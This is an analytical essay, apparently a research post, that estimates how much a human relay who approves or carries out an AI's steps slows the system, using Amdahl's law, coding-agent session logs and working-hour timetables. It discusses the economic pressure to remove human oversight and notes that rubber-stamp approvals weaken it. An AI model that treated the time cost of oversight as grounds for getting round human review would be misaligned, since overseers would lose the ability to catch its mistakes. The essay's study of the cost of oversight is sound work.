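# What a human relay costs an AI: relay latency compared with the length of each step

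## Recommending a step or taking it: the claim and its premises

An AI system that investigates a question usually works in a loop. It chooses a step that should yield information, the step runs, and the system reads the result and chooses the next step. A step here is one request for information together with its answer, such as a web search, a program run, or a laboratory experiment.

An autonomous system takes each step in the loop itself, without waiting for a person. Developers can instead have the system only recommend each step. A person then acts as a relay, carrying out the step or approving it, and returning the result. People tolerate relays mostly for safety, because the person has a chance to catch the system's mistakes before they do harm.

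How much a relay's delay matters seems to depend on how long the step would take without it. Suppose a person needs an hour to notice an AI's recommendation, act on it and report back. A web search that returns in five seconds now takes an hour and five seconds. A cell culture that has to grow for five days now takes 121 hours instead of 120. If that comparison carries over to whole investigations, an AI loses most of its usefulness if it has to ask a person to run every search, but almost none if it has to ask a person to run every long experiment.

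### Oracles, tools and agents

The argument over whether AI should act or only advise is older than today's systems, and it has its own terms. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A tool AI works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows its working to a person, who decides what to do. An agent works out the action and takes it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Karnofsky described tools and agents as each following two instructions. The first, which they share, is to calculate which action would maximise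 some quantity, given the existing data. The second is to summarise that calculation for a human reader, in a tool, or to execute the action, in an agent. A programmer who can separate the two instructions can leave out the execution, and Karnofsky thought the result would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

He also distinguished tools from oracles. Writers on oracles had mostly pictured an agent with its own goals, confined to a box and made to answer questions, whereas a tool in his sense has no goals. The difference hardly matters for timing, because in both cases somebody else has to act.

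Karnofsky considered the objection that a program may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself an action. His answer, reprinted in the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is that the tool treats its data as fixed. It may have a short list of safe actions chosen in advance by its developers, such as queries to Google's programming interface. For anything beyond the list, it suggests what further data to collect and explains why. As developers gain experience, they can drop particular steps of human review that have worked as intended.

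This is almost exactly the relay arrangement. Karnofsky exempted the programmed query because it is simple and safe. It also takes only a moment, so routing it through a person would account for nearly all the delay. A system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's original post described the same drift at work, where a script starts out answering a question and, once it does so reliably, the administrator gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

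Karnofsky later thought less of the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled once thinking that the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for why experts seemed unworried about AI risk, a view he had since given up. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds the technical reason that with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, an effective agent may be much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but with a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. This doubt concerns whether a good tool can be built and doesn't address how much a human relay would slow it down.

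### Amdahl's law and the trading example

The best-known economic reply comes from the essayist Gwern, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it is sped up.

The law takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was arguing against machines with many processors working in parallel. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed went on housekeeping, such as moving data around, and that this work seemed to have to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve the share but would hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors shared the rest. His paper contains no equations, but the usual modern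 form is short:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted chip design, uses a case in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time and an AI does it twenty times faster. If the whole job originally took 100 hours, the writing shrinks from 20 hours to one and the other 80 hours stay the same, so the job now takes 81 hours and is 1.235 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote candidates instantly, the job would still take 80 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 1.25.

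Gwern puts the human overseer in the place of those 80 hours. High-frequency trading firms use algorithms to buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the algorithm accounts for half the time each decision takes, then no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm's decisions more than twice as fast. In the formula, f is one half, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Gwern calls this a crippling disadvantage, but adds that limiting human involvement has a drawback too. With few people in the loop, trading firms may struggle to find a software fault before the losses mount.

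The twofold speedup understates the pressure to remove the person, because the speedup grows as the machine improves. If a decision takes ten seconds, five for the person and five for the machine, removing the person doubles the speed. (Real trading is far quicker, but only the proportions matter here.) If the machine becomes ten times faster, a decision takes 5.5 seconds, five of them the person's, and removing the person makes it eleven times as fast. Gwern makes the same point, that the better the AI, the more there is to gain from replacing the human. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models AI-assisted work with the same structure, where human thinking about the unfamiliar parts of a task is the share that extra AI agents cannot shorten.

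Developers have largely behaved as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the labs' push towards agents to user demand and investor excitement.

But the trading example is extreme, and Gwern's essay also illustrates tool AI with an example at the opposite extreme, in which a model predicts which chemical compounds might make useful drugs and doctors then run the trials. Suppose the human relay adds a week to a trial that lasts two years. Removing that week makes the process about 1% faster, and a better AI changes this little because it doesn't shorten the trial. In both examples, by Amdahl's law, the time saved by removing the relay depends on the relay's share of the total time.

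Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they choose their own data. A relay reduces this advantage less than it might seem, because a system that recommends experiments also chooses its data, though only at the pace of the person who runs them. Many of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which part of an input to spend computation on, also happen inside the machine, where nobody proposes to put a relay.

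### The case for an AI that only recommends

Several people working on AI think that a system that never acts can keep most of the value of one that does, and the case for this is stronger than the trading example suggests. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities attached, without pursuing goals in the world. They argue that it could support research even when the research needs experiments.

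In the procedure Bengio and colleagues describe, the AI uses the data so far to form competing theories and estimate how probable each one is. It then proposes experiments, favouring those whose outcomes should most reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. People perform or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats. Since nobody could list every possible experiment, the procedure would use a separately trained generator to propose informative ones and a further check to screen out dangerous or unethical proposals.

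The system's designers deliberately keep a gap between the AI and the world. Each query starts afresh, with no memory of earlier ones. The designers note that feeding the AI's outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn the AI into an agent, which they want to avoid for safety reasons.

How much a human relay slows the work depends on how long each experiment takes. The fields named in the proposal include biology, materials science and drug discovery, where an experiment can easily take days and the relay would add little by comparison. But "perform or simulate" also covers simulated experiments, which may finish in a second. In that case, nearly all of the cycle is spent waiting for a person to start the simulation and copy back the answer.

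A different defence appeals to specialisation. On this view, agents are useful, but most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and the part that acts is a thin layer on top. In chat models of the GPT-3.5 generation, text prediction took up nearly all of the training computation. Such a model could hardly have gone through that many rounds of learning if it had needed to take an action and wait for the world's response each time. This is a reasonable account of where the model's ability came from, but it does not cover what the trained model loses when it needs a fact that is not in its data and has to send a person to get it. The argument does depend on waiting time, though, since learning from stored data is fast partly because the data are already there.

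### The claim in four premises

Nobody appears to have published a general claim about relays and step lengths for AI systems. The closest is Gwern's argument about one kind of work in which every step is short. The general claim can be put together from the pieces above, and it needs four premises.

1. A relay adds a roughly fixed amount of time to each step. This is the relay latency: the extra time that exists only because a person stands between the AI and the step.
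2. Step durations differ between domains by many orders of magnitude. The step duration is the time the step itself takes once started, whoever started it. A web search takes seconds or less, and a clinical trial can take years.
3. The steps are serial. Each depends on the result of the one before, so none can start early.
4. The value lost follows the time lost. A system that gets through a tenth of the steps in a given period delivers something like a tenth of the value.

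If all four hold, the value of autonomy is high where steps are short and low where they are long.

These premises cover only time. They leave out whatever safety the relay provides, which is the usual reason for having one, and its effect on the quality of the work. A relay can make the work better or worse. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer assistance, the human partner at first contributed a good deal. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

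Of the four premises, the spread in step durations is hardly in doubt, but the assumption that steps are serial looks much less certain. *Between Spark and Silicon* states that real workflows are not serial, and that their length depends on task dependencies, competition for resources and when people are available. A person who receives twenty unrelated searches can run them in one sitting, so the system waits once instead of twenty times. How much this helps must depend on the work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed groups of AI models on shared tasks and found that extra models helped most on tasks with many independent parts and hardly at all on heavily serial ones.

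The inference from lost time to lost value may be weaker still. It holds in trading, where a late answer is often worthless, but many answers are worth nearly as much a week later. An AI can also work on something else while it waits for a result. *The Novelty Bottleneck* similarly suggests using agents to take on more routine problems in the same time, instead of finishing a fixed set sooner. Even the first premise, that relay latency is "roughly fixed", needs some care, because it has to cover both a click of approval from someone already at the screen and a request that arrives late on a Friday night.

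## How long a human relay takes

Relay latency has the same five parts whether it lasts two seconds or a weekend. The person has to notice the request, read it, decide what to do, carry it out, and return the result to the AI.

The time a person takes to notice the request varies most, because it depends on where they are and hardly at all on what the AI has asked. Reading and deciding take longer when the request is difficult. Carrying out the step can take one click or an afternoon. Returning the result takes no time if the software does it automatically, but can take minutes if someone has to copy it from another program.

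*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes ways to assess AI agents, similarly divides the delay when an agent hands control to a person. Evaluators would time how long the person takes to acknowledge the handoff and, separately, how long until the person is competently in control. The second can take much longer because someone who has seen an alert still has to work out what the agent was doing.

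A person who is already watching an AI doesn't have to notice a request before responding. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives timings for CowPilot, a system in which a person watches an AI use a web browser and can step in by hand. People spent an average of 23.9 seconds intervening in standard tasks and 13.8 seconds in free-form ones, while the agent's own work took 93.1 and 71.7 seconds. But people had to monitor the agent the whole time, and they preferred a later version that involved them only when needed. That version frees their attention, but they have to notice requests again.

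### Approving, carrying and doing

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, asked whether users act as operators who start and guide the work, approvers who accept the agent's solution, or observers who only watch. How long a person delays an AI's step depends on whether they approve it, carry messages, or do the work by hand.

An approver reads the proposed step and allows it, and the software then runs it. The relay latency is the time the approver takes to notice the step, read it, decide and click. A messenger may not need to decide anything, but has to move text in both directions, for example by pasting the AI's query into a search engine and pasting the results back.

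Manual work is harder to classify. A laboratory technician may spend hours preparing samples for an experiment that an AI recommended, but most of those hours may not count as relay latency. If no robot in the laboratory can prepare the samples, an AI that could order its own experiments would still need the technician, so the preparation time is part of the step's duration. If a robot could prepare them in ten minutes and the technician takes forty, the relay adds thirty minutes, plus the time before the technician saw the request.

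An approval can also be too quick, since a relay latency near zero may mean that nobody is really checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice serious errors by showing them some flawed proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the official policy implies.

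### Waits in recorded coding sessions

The most detailed timings come from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer and log the time of each event. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected these logs from 43 developers who used the agents Claude Code and Codex in their everyday work. The logs cover 4,265 sessions and about 430,000 tool calls, which are actions an agent takes outside the model, such as reading a file or running a command.

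In each session, the developer makes a request and the agent works on it alone, calling the model 8.8 times on average before it answers. Zhu and colleagues measured the wait from the previous logged event to the developer's next message. The median was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes. One wait in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted longer than 13.9 hours.

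Waiting for the human took up 92.3% of all session time, much of it in sessions that developers had left open for hours or days. When Zhu and colleagues counted every gap longer than an hour as exactly one hour, the share fell to 64.3%.

These waits are an imperfect measure of relay latency because the developers were also directing the work. Zhu and colleagues describe a developer as reading the output, thinking, and typing the next request. Some of that thinking goes into choosing the next task, which a relay does not have to do because the AI has already chosen the step. The waits also include time away from the computer, such as meals and sleep.

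Some developers were probably busy with another agent. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven technical staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One of the seven averaged at least 2.32 main agents running at once on active days. That person would seem absent in one agent's log while typing to another agent. METR avoided this problem by counting a person as working in any ten-minute window in which they typed a message in any session.

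All these causes make the waits longer than a relay's would be, but others make them shorter. A developer may add a second message a few seconds after the first, and the gap between the two counts as a very quick reply. Sessions that the developer never returned to add no wait, so the data leave out the slowest case, a relay who never answers. The developers also seldom had to carry out a step by hand before replying, as a relay does. The logs come from the research group's own work, and habits in other workplaces may differ considerably.

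### When the agent asks a question

A better comparison is a moment when the agent stops to ask the person for something. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has timings for two Claude Code tools that do this, though they come from a later and larger collection of 8,058 sessions from 52 users.

The first tool lets the agent ask its user a question. Typical calls to it take seconds to minutes, according to the latency chart at SyFI TraceLab. Yet the total time for all calls was about 664 hours, more than for any other Claude Code tool except the one that runs commands.

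With the second tool, the agent presents a plan and waits for the user's approval. SyFI TraceLab lists 672 calls totaling about 239 hours, an average of 21 minutes per approval. The user doesn't have to think of a new task here, and few plans can take 21 minutes to read, so the user was probably away for most of that time. Just ten overnight waits of fourteen hours each would account for 140 of the 239 hours.

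Approvals of single commands are harder to time. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues could subtract the time each command ran from the full time between the agent's call and its result. Over about 253,000 calls, the difference had a median of 0.13 seconds, a mean of 1.11 seconds and a 99th percentile of 10.0 seconds. This is only an upper bound on any wait for approval, because it also includes the time to start the command and return its output.

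A person can't read and approve a command in 0.13 seconds, so most of these commands must have run without approval because the developers' settings allowed it. The low average is evidence that the agent rarely had to ask, but it doesn't show how long an approval took when it did.

### Idle time in GitHub Copilot

A far larger set of timings comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users in the United States from the first week of June 2026. They did not time people's replies directly, but measured how long each session's memory and computing power sat idle, to work out when a server could release them.

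They divide a session into turns, each consisting of one prompt from the user and everything the agent does in response. Three of their figures cover the time between turns.

| Idle figure | Median | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Between model calls | 2.9 minutes | From the last model call of one turn to the first of the next |
| Between tool calls | 4.1 minutes | The same wait, plus the time the model spends on its final answer and on the new prompt |
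| User idle time | 25.2 minutes | Time between turns, on a chart that counts sessions instead of gaps |

The 2.9 minutes between model calls is the closest figure to a human wait, because every turn begins and ends with a model call. It is about twice the median Zhu and colleagues found. Copilot's waits also have a long tail, with one in twenty lasting more than 75 minutes.

The 25.2-minute figure seems to be calculated per session, perhaps by adding up the gaps in each one. It can hardly describe all sessions, because the median session lasted only 4.2 minutes. It may cover only sessions in which the user came back at least once. Liu and colleagues use both 2.9 and 25 minutes for the typical idle period after a turn, though one is almost nine times the other. The 2.9-minute figure is the better estimate of how long a user takes to reply.

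A third set of logs shows waits of a similar length. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,037 sessions with a coding agent over 24 hours. Most idle intervals lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. The median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools. The paper lists human approval as one cause of the pauses, but the intervals also include waits for tools and for other agents. A 24-hour record also can't show waits of several days.

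Liu and colleagues also trained a program on 150,000 sessions to predict, at the end of each turn, how long the session would stay idle. It scored 0.73 at predicting whether a wait would exceed one minute, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most useful predictors were the average wait so far in the session and the number of turns completed. So a session with long waits tends to keep having them, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

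The same developers, using the same tools, produced waits from seconds to many hours. The premise that a relay adds a roughly fixed amount of time can therefore hold only if relay latency means an average, and then it matters which average.

### Median waits and mean waits

The median describes a typical single wait, but a series of steps takes as long as all its waits added together. If an investigation has *N* serial steps with relay latencies r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_N, then

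total wait = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

and its expected value is *N* times the mean of r. This holds even if the waits are related, for instance because a person who is slow once is likely to be slow again. The median doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose an AI needs 100 serial steps and at each one must wait for a person who replies like the developers in the TraceLab logs. Multiplying the median reply time by 100 gives a total wait of 140 minutes, or a little over two hours, while using the mean gives 4,670 minutes, or more than three days.

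The reason is that 100 waits should include about ten longer than 20 minutes and one longer than 13.9 hours. That single wait lasts about six times as long as the whole estimate based on the median. In the later collection at SyFI TraceLab, 70 to 80% of waits ended within five minutes but made up less than 3% of the idle time, while waits of more than an hour made up about 90%.

For a short series, however, the mean can overstate the typical wait. Ten steps have an expected total wait of almost eight hours, but a few runs with an extremely long delay raise that average. If the waits are independent, about nine runs in ten will contain no wait as long as 13.9 hours, and most will finish well before the expected time. With 100 steps, the chance of avoiding such a wait falls to 37%. A person who seems fast when relaying a handful of searches in one sitting may therefore be very slow over a long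 project.

Preventing the longest absences would speed up a relay much more than making each approval quicker. A better approval screen might save ten seconds per step, which hardly changes a mean wait of 46.7 minutes. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at one hour, the average human time per session fell from 7.6 hours to 1.2. If the mean wait fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about seven minutes, although the median would stay at 1.4. A team could get somewhere near this if a second person took over any request that had waited too long.

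The relay latency to use in a calculation depends on how long the person leaves requests waiting. One and a half to three minutes is reasonable for someone who stays at the screen, seven minutes for someone who never leaves a request for more than an hour, and 47 minutes for someone who comes and goes as these developers did. The opening example of the web search and the cell culture assumed an hour, which is close to the mean for coding sessions but more than forty times the median.

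### Slower channels

Developers in a coding session have usually asked for the work themselves and want the answer. Someone who receives requests by email, or reviews them for a whole organisation, may have less reason to hurry. There seem to be no comparable measurements for these channels.

Software settings give a rough idea of the delays that developers expect. Open Analysi, an open-source system for analysing alerts, can pause a task and send a question to a person through the workplace chat service Slack. It saves its progress and resumes when someone clicks an answer. By default, the question expires after four hours. This limit suggests that the developers didn't expect every reply within minutes, although it is a design choice and not a measured response time.

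Expiry also makes the average wait harder to interpret. If a team records only the questions that people answered, its mean leaves out the slowest cases. With a four-hour limit, no recorded wait can exceed four hours, so the average would look acceptable even if half the questions had expired.

A review queue can add a long delay even when the reviewer works quickly. If each request takes two minutes to check and thirty are already waiting, a new one waits an hour before anyone reads it. One person who relays for many AI systems can therefore work steadily all day and still add an hour to each step.

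## How the slowdown follows from the two times

The slowdown from a relay depends on the step duration, d, the relay latency, r, and the model time, m, which is the time the AI spends reading the last result and choosing the next step. Without a relay, the time from one step to the next is the cycle time, c = d + m.

### The formula

Suppose an investigation needs n serial steps. An autonomous system goes through the cycle n times, so its total time is

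n(d + m) = nc

Designers of AI agents already add up time in this way. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, add the model's computing time to the time its tool call takes, and sum over all the steps. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, treat two programs that pass work back and forth, and multiply the expected time of one round by the number of rounds. Neither sum includes a person. With a person who adds r to every step, the total becomes

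n(d + m + r) = n(c + r)

Dividing the second total by the first gives the slowdown:

slowdown = (c + r)/c = 1 + r/c

The number of steps cancels out. A relay that makes ten steps five times slower also makes a thousand steps five times slower, although the longer series loses a hundred times as many hours. (Amdahl's law gives the same figure for the speed-up from cutting the relay's time to zero.)

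Often the more useful question is how much gets done by a deadline. In a period of length T, the autonomous system completes T/c steps and the relayed system completes T/(c + r), so

share of steps kept = c/(c + r)

If a cycle takes one minute and the person adds four, the slowdown is a factor of 5 and the share kept is one fifth. The relayed system completes 12 steps in an hour instead of 60. The loss of value may or may not be proportional to the loss of steps.

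Real steps and waits vary, but over a long series both formulas still hold if c and r are means. Averaging the shares of individual steps gives the wrong result, because slow steps take up more of the total time. Suppose every cycle takes 10 seconds, and the person adds nothing to half the steps and 20 seconds to the other half. The share is 100% on the quick steps and 33% on the slow ones, which averages 67%. But a quick step and a slow step together take 40 seconds instead of 20, so the true share is 50%.

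### Why model time counts

Comparing the person's delay only with the step itself overstates the slowdown when the AI thinks for a long time between steps. Suppose an AI thinks for an hour before each five-second search. A relay that adds one minute makes each search thirteen times as long, but the whole cycle grows only from 60 minutes and 5 seconds to 61 minutes and 5 seconds, an increase of less than 2%.

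For coding agents, model time is usually the larger part of the cycle. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median step had 4.9 seconds of model time and 0.1 seconds of tool time. If a person adds 84 seconds to such a step, the full cycle of about five seconds slows by a factor of about 18. Measured against tool time alone, the slowdown would be a factor of more than 800.

The means are less lopsided, at 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time, because the 4% of tool calls that ran for more than a minute took up 85% of all tool time. With a mean cycle of 28.3 seconds, the same 84-second relay gives a slowdown of 4.0, and leaving out model time would raise that to 6.0. The true cycle is probably somewhat shorter than 28.3 seconds, since the tool times include questions the agent asked its user.

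Step duration includes some time when nothing useful happens, such as the time a job waits in a queue. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tests ideas by training models on a shared computing cluster. The agent takes a few seconds to search the literature, under a minute to edit the code, and seconds to submit the job. The job then waits in the cluster's queue, often for longer than any other part of the cycle takes. Training then takes minutes to days, and the agent reads the result in seconds.

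The agent would wait in that queue with or without a person, so the queueing time is part of d. A congested cluster therefore makes a human relay look better, because the person adds the same delay to a longer cycle.

The same relay delay slows a faster model by a larger factor. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives timings from simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75. If each task also needed one approval that took 46.7 minutes, the totals would be about 87 and 122 minutes. The newer model would then save 29% of the time instead of 47%, and the relay would slow it by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the older model.

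### A search loop and a three-day experiment

The waits in the coding logs give two values of r to try. The median, 84 seconds, represents an attentive person, and the mean, 46.7 minutes, represents one who comes and goes.

The first example is an AI that searches the web in a loop with a 10-second cycle. With the attentive person, each cycle takes 94 seconds, which is 9.4 times as long, so the AI completes about 11% as many steps in the same time. With the person who comes and goes, each cycle takes 2,812 seconds, about 281 times as long.

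A human relay barely slows an AI whose experiments each run for 72 hours. A few minutes of model time would be negligible in a cycle that long, so c is effectively 72 hours. The AI completes about 0.03% fewer steps with the attentive person and about 1.1% fewer with the other. If it ran these experiments back to back, it would take some 25 years to fall one experiment behind with the first person and about nine months with the second.

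Using the mean delay instead of the median changes the time the searches take by a factor of 30, but the time the experiments take by only about 1%. Estimating how much a relay slows short steps therefore requires good data on how long people take to respond. For multi-day steps, a rough guess would be enough if the delay were the same at all hours.

### How long a step has to be

The formula for the share of steps kept also works in reverse. To keep a share s, the cycle has to last at least

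c = r × s/(1 − s)

With a human relay, an AI completes half as many steps in the same time as it would without one if its cycle is as long as the relay latency, and 90% as many if its cycle is nine times as long as the latency.

| Share of steps kept | Cycle time needed | If r is 84 seconds | If r is 46.7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | r/9 | 9.3 seconds | 5.2 minutes |
| 50% | r | 84 seconds | 46.7 minutes |
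| 90% | 9r | 12.6 minutes | 7 hours |
| 95% | 19r | 26.6 minutes | 14.8 hours |
| 99% | 99r | 2.3 hours | 3.2 days |

With either person, an AI keeps less than 10% of its steps if its cycle is under nine seconds, and at least 90% if its cycle is over seven hours. Between those limits, the share it keeps depends heavily on the person. An AI with a 30-minute cycle keeps 96% of its steps with the attentive relay and 39% with the other.

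A quicker person would help more when the steps are short. If the attentive relay cut the delay from 84 seconds to 42, the search loop would complete 1.8 times as many searches in the same time, while the three-day experiment would speed up by less than 0.02%.

On a large computing cluster at Harvard, the speed gap between coding agents and people also narrowed as the unit of work got longer. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute and the people 0.17, a ratio of 20.8. The paper also covers a longer loop, in which a user submits a job, checks on it, edits something and submits again. This took the agents a median of 16.3 minutes and the people 30.1 minutes, so the agents were only 1.9 times as fast. Within three hours, agents had finished 91.3% of their loops and people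 88.8%.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't test the formula, because the people were doing their own work, not relaying for an AI. They may also have been working on different problems from the agents, and the agents submitted many more jobs that finished within a minute.

### When the person goes home

So far r has not depended on when a step ends. But a person who keeps working hours may add no delay to a result that arrives at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and 64 hours to one that arrives just after 5 p.m. on a Friday.

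Suppose a person is present on weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00. During those hours, the person can start a step at any moment, including 17:00 exactly, and hands over each result immediately. Steps keep running overnight and at weekends, and the model time is short enough to ignore. An autonomous system can start steps and collect results throughout the 168-hour week.

Two-hour steps can start at 9:00, 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 and 17:00. The last one finishes at 19:00, and the human doesn't relay its result until morning. That makes five steps a day and 25 a week, compared with 84 a week for the autonomous system.

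A 20-hour step that starts at 9:00 on Monday finishes at 5:00 on Tuesday and waits four hours for the person to arrive. The steps started on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday also wait four hours, and Friday's step waits until Monday. The relayed system completes 5 steps a week and the autonomous one completes 8.4.

With 72-hour steps, one step runs from Monday morning to Thursday morning and the next from Thursday to Sunday. The second result then waits a day until the person comes in on Monday, so the relayed system completes 2 steps a week, compared with 2.33 without the relay. A seven-day step that starts on Monday at 9:00 ends the following Monday at 9:00, just as the person comes in, so the relay adds no delay.

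| Step duration | Steps per week, autonomous | Steps per week, relayed | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 84 | 25 | 70% |
| 20 hours | 8.4 | 5 | 40% |
| 72 hours | 2.33 | 2 | 14% |
| 120 hours | 1.4 | 1 | 29% |
| 168 hours | 1 | 1 | 0% |

An AI working in three-day steps can therefore lose 14% of its steps to waiting for a person who responds instantly when at work. That is about thirteen times the loss from the fixed delay of 46.7 minutes. The formula still holds if r is the average wait that the timetable produces. Here the week's 24 hours of waiting are spread across two steps, so r is 12 hours and the share of steps kept is 72/84, or 86%. But r can't be measured separately from the step, because the wait depends on when the step ends, which depends on the step's length.

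Five-day steps are slowed more than three-day ones. A five-day step that starts on Monday morning finishes on Saturday morning, and the result waits 48 hours, until Monday. The cell culture from the opening example, which took 121 hours with a relay that added an hour, would take 168 hours on this timetable. Longer steps tend to be slowed less, but the day on which a step ends can matter more than its length.

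The longest possible wait in an ordinary week is the 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. With r set to 64 hours, a system needs steps of at least 24 days to be sure of keeping 90% of them, no matter when they end. Most steps of several days will be followed by a shorter wait, but their length alone doesn't guarantee it.

For very short steps, the person's timetable has a limited effect. The person is present for 40 of the week's 168 hours, so with an instant relay the AI can work about 24% of the time, a slowdown of 4.2 times. Any relay delay during working hours multiplies this slowdown. A search loop with a 10-second cycle and an 84-second relay is 9.4 times slower during working hours and about 39 times slower over the week. Multiplying by 4.2 would be wrong for the 46.7-minute mean, because the coding logs already include nights and weekends.

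Small delays can also have large effects near closing time. If the person takes 84 seconds to hand over each two-hour step, the fifth start of the day slips to just after 17:05. The person has left by then, so the weekly total drops from 25 steps to 20.

A team can recover some of the lost time by running short steps during the week and saving a long one for the weekend. For example, a three-day step that starts at 9:00 on Friday ends at 9:00 on Monday. This works only if the long step is the one the investigation needs next, which is partly luck in a strictly serial investigation.

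Real timetables are less clear-cut than this one. The *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) records jobs at a French computing centre, many of which need a person to submit them or to look after the software that submits them. Submissions were higher in office hours and on weekdays, but the difference was "not dramatic", presumably because some people work late or submit a batch of jobs before leaving. An AI that works all week is realistic, at least for computing, since the agents that Zheng and colleagues observed kept running trials through nights and weekends.

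In a laboratory where only a technician can load the samples and no technician works on Sunday, an autonomous AI would also have to wait until Monday. The laboratory's staffing causes the lost day, and removing the relay would not recover it. The relay accounts for the 14% only if a machine could have started the next experiment.

### Steps side by side

The derivation also assumes that steps run one after another. Independent steps can run at the same time, and their waits overlap. Yang and Zhu treat a set of parallel steps as taking as long as the slowest one. Cao and colleagues extend this to a whole plan, which takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

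Parallel steps reduce the hours lost to a relay, but not necessarily the slowdown. Suppose an AI needs a hundred searches and can arrange them in five rounds of twenty, with a 10-second cycle for each round. Alone, it takes 50 seconds. With a person who adds 84 seconds to each round, it takes 470 seconds, which is still 9.4 times as long. But the person has now cost it seven minutes, whereas a hundred separate relays would have cost 2.3 hours. (This takes for granted that the person can relay twenty searches as quickly as one, which depends on how the steps are grouped.)

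The slowdown is smaller if the autonomous system can run only one step at a time. Computer networks have the same problem. *Abstract Sliding Windows*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, describes a sender that transmits one packet and waits for an acknowledgement before sending the next. In its example, the sender could transmit six packets in the time one acknowledgement takes to return, so it uses only a sixth of the link's capacity. With four packets waiting for acknowledgement at once, it uses two thirds, and with six it uses all of it.

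An AI could similarly keep several independent lines of inquiry open, and work on one while the others wait for the person. To match an autonomous system that follows a single line, it needs (c + r)/c lines, which is equal to the slowdown. For the search loop, that means ten lines with the attentive relay and about 281 with the person who comes and goes. A large project could plausibly have ten unrelated questions, but 281 seems harder to reach, and one person would probably struggle to answer them all.

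Useful work that doesn't depend on the answer also shortens the effective wait. If an AI has 30 minutes of such work and the person takes 46.7 minutes, the relay adds only 16.7 minutes. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse a mathematical model in which agents can search for missing information, work on other parts of the task, or ask a person. In their model, an agent with more independent work can be better off asking sooner, because the person may answer while it is busy.

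### One person, several systems

In the model that Wang and colleagues analyse, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Some people already work this way. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the median OpenAI employee had the agent running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent time per day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

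How many systems a person can serve depends on h, the time the person actually spends handling each step. This is usually much shorter than r, which also includes the time before the person notices. Each system needs the person for h and then runs by itself for c, so one person can keep at most

1 + c/h

systems going without a queue. If handling takes two minutes, a person could in principle serve about 2,160 systems that each run 72-hour experiments. For systems with a 10-second search cycle, the answer is one.

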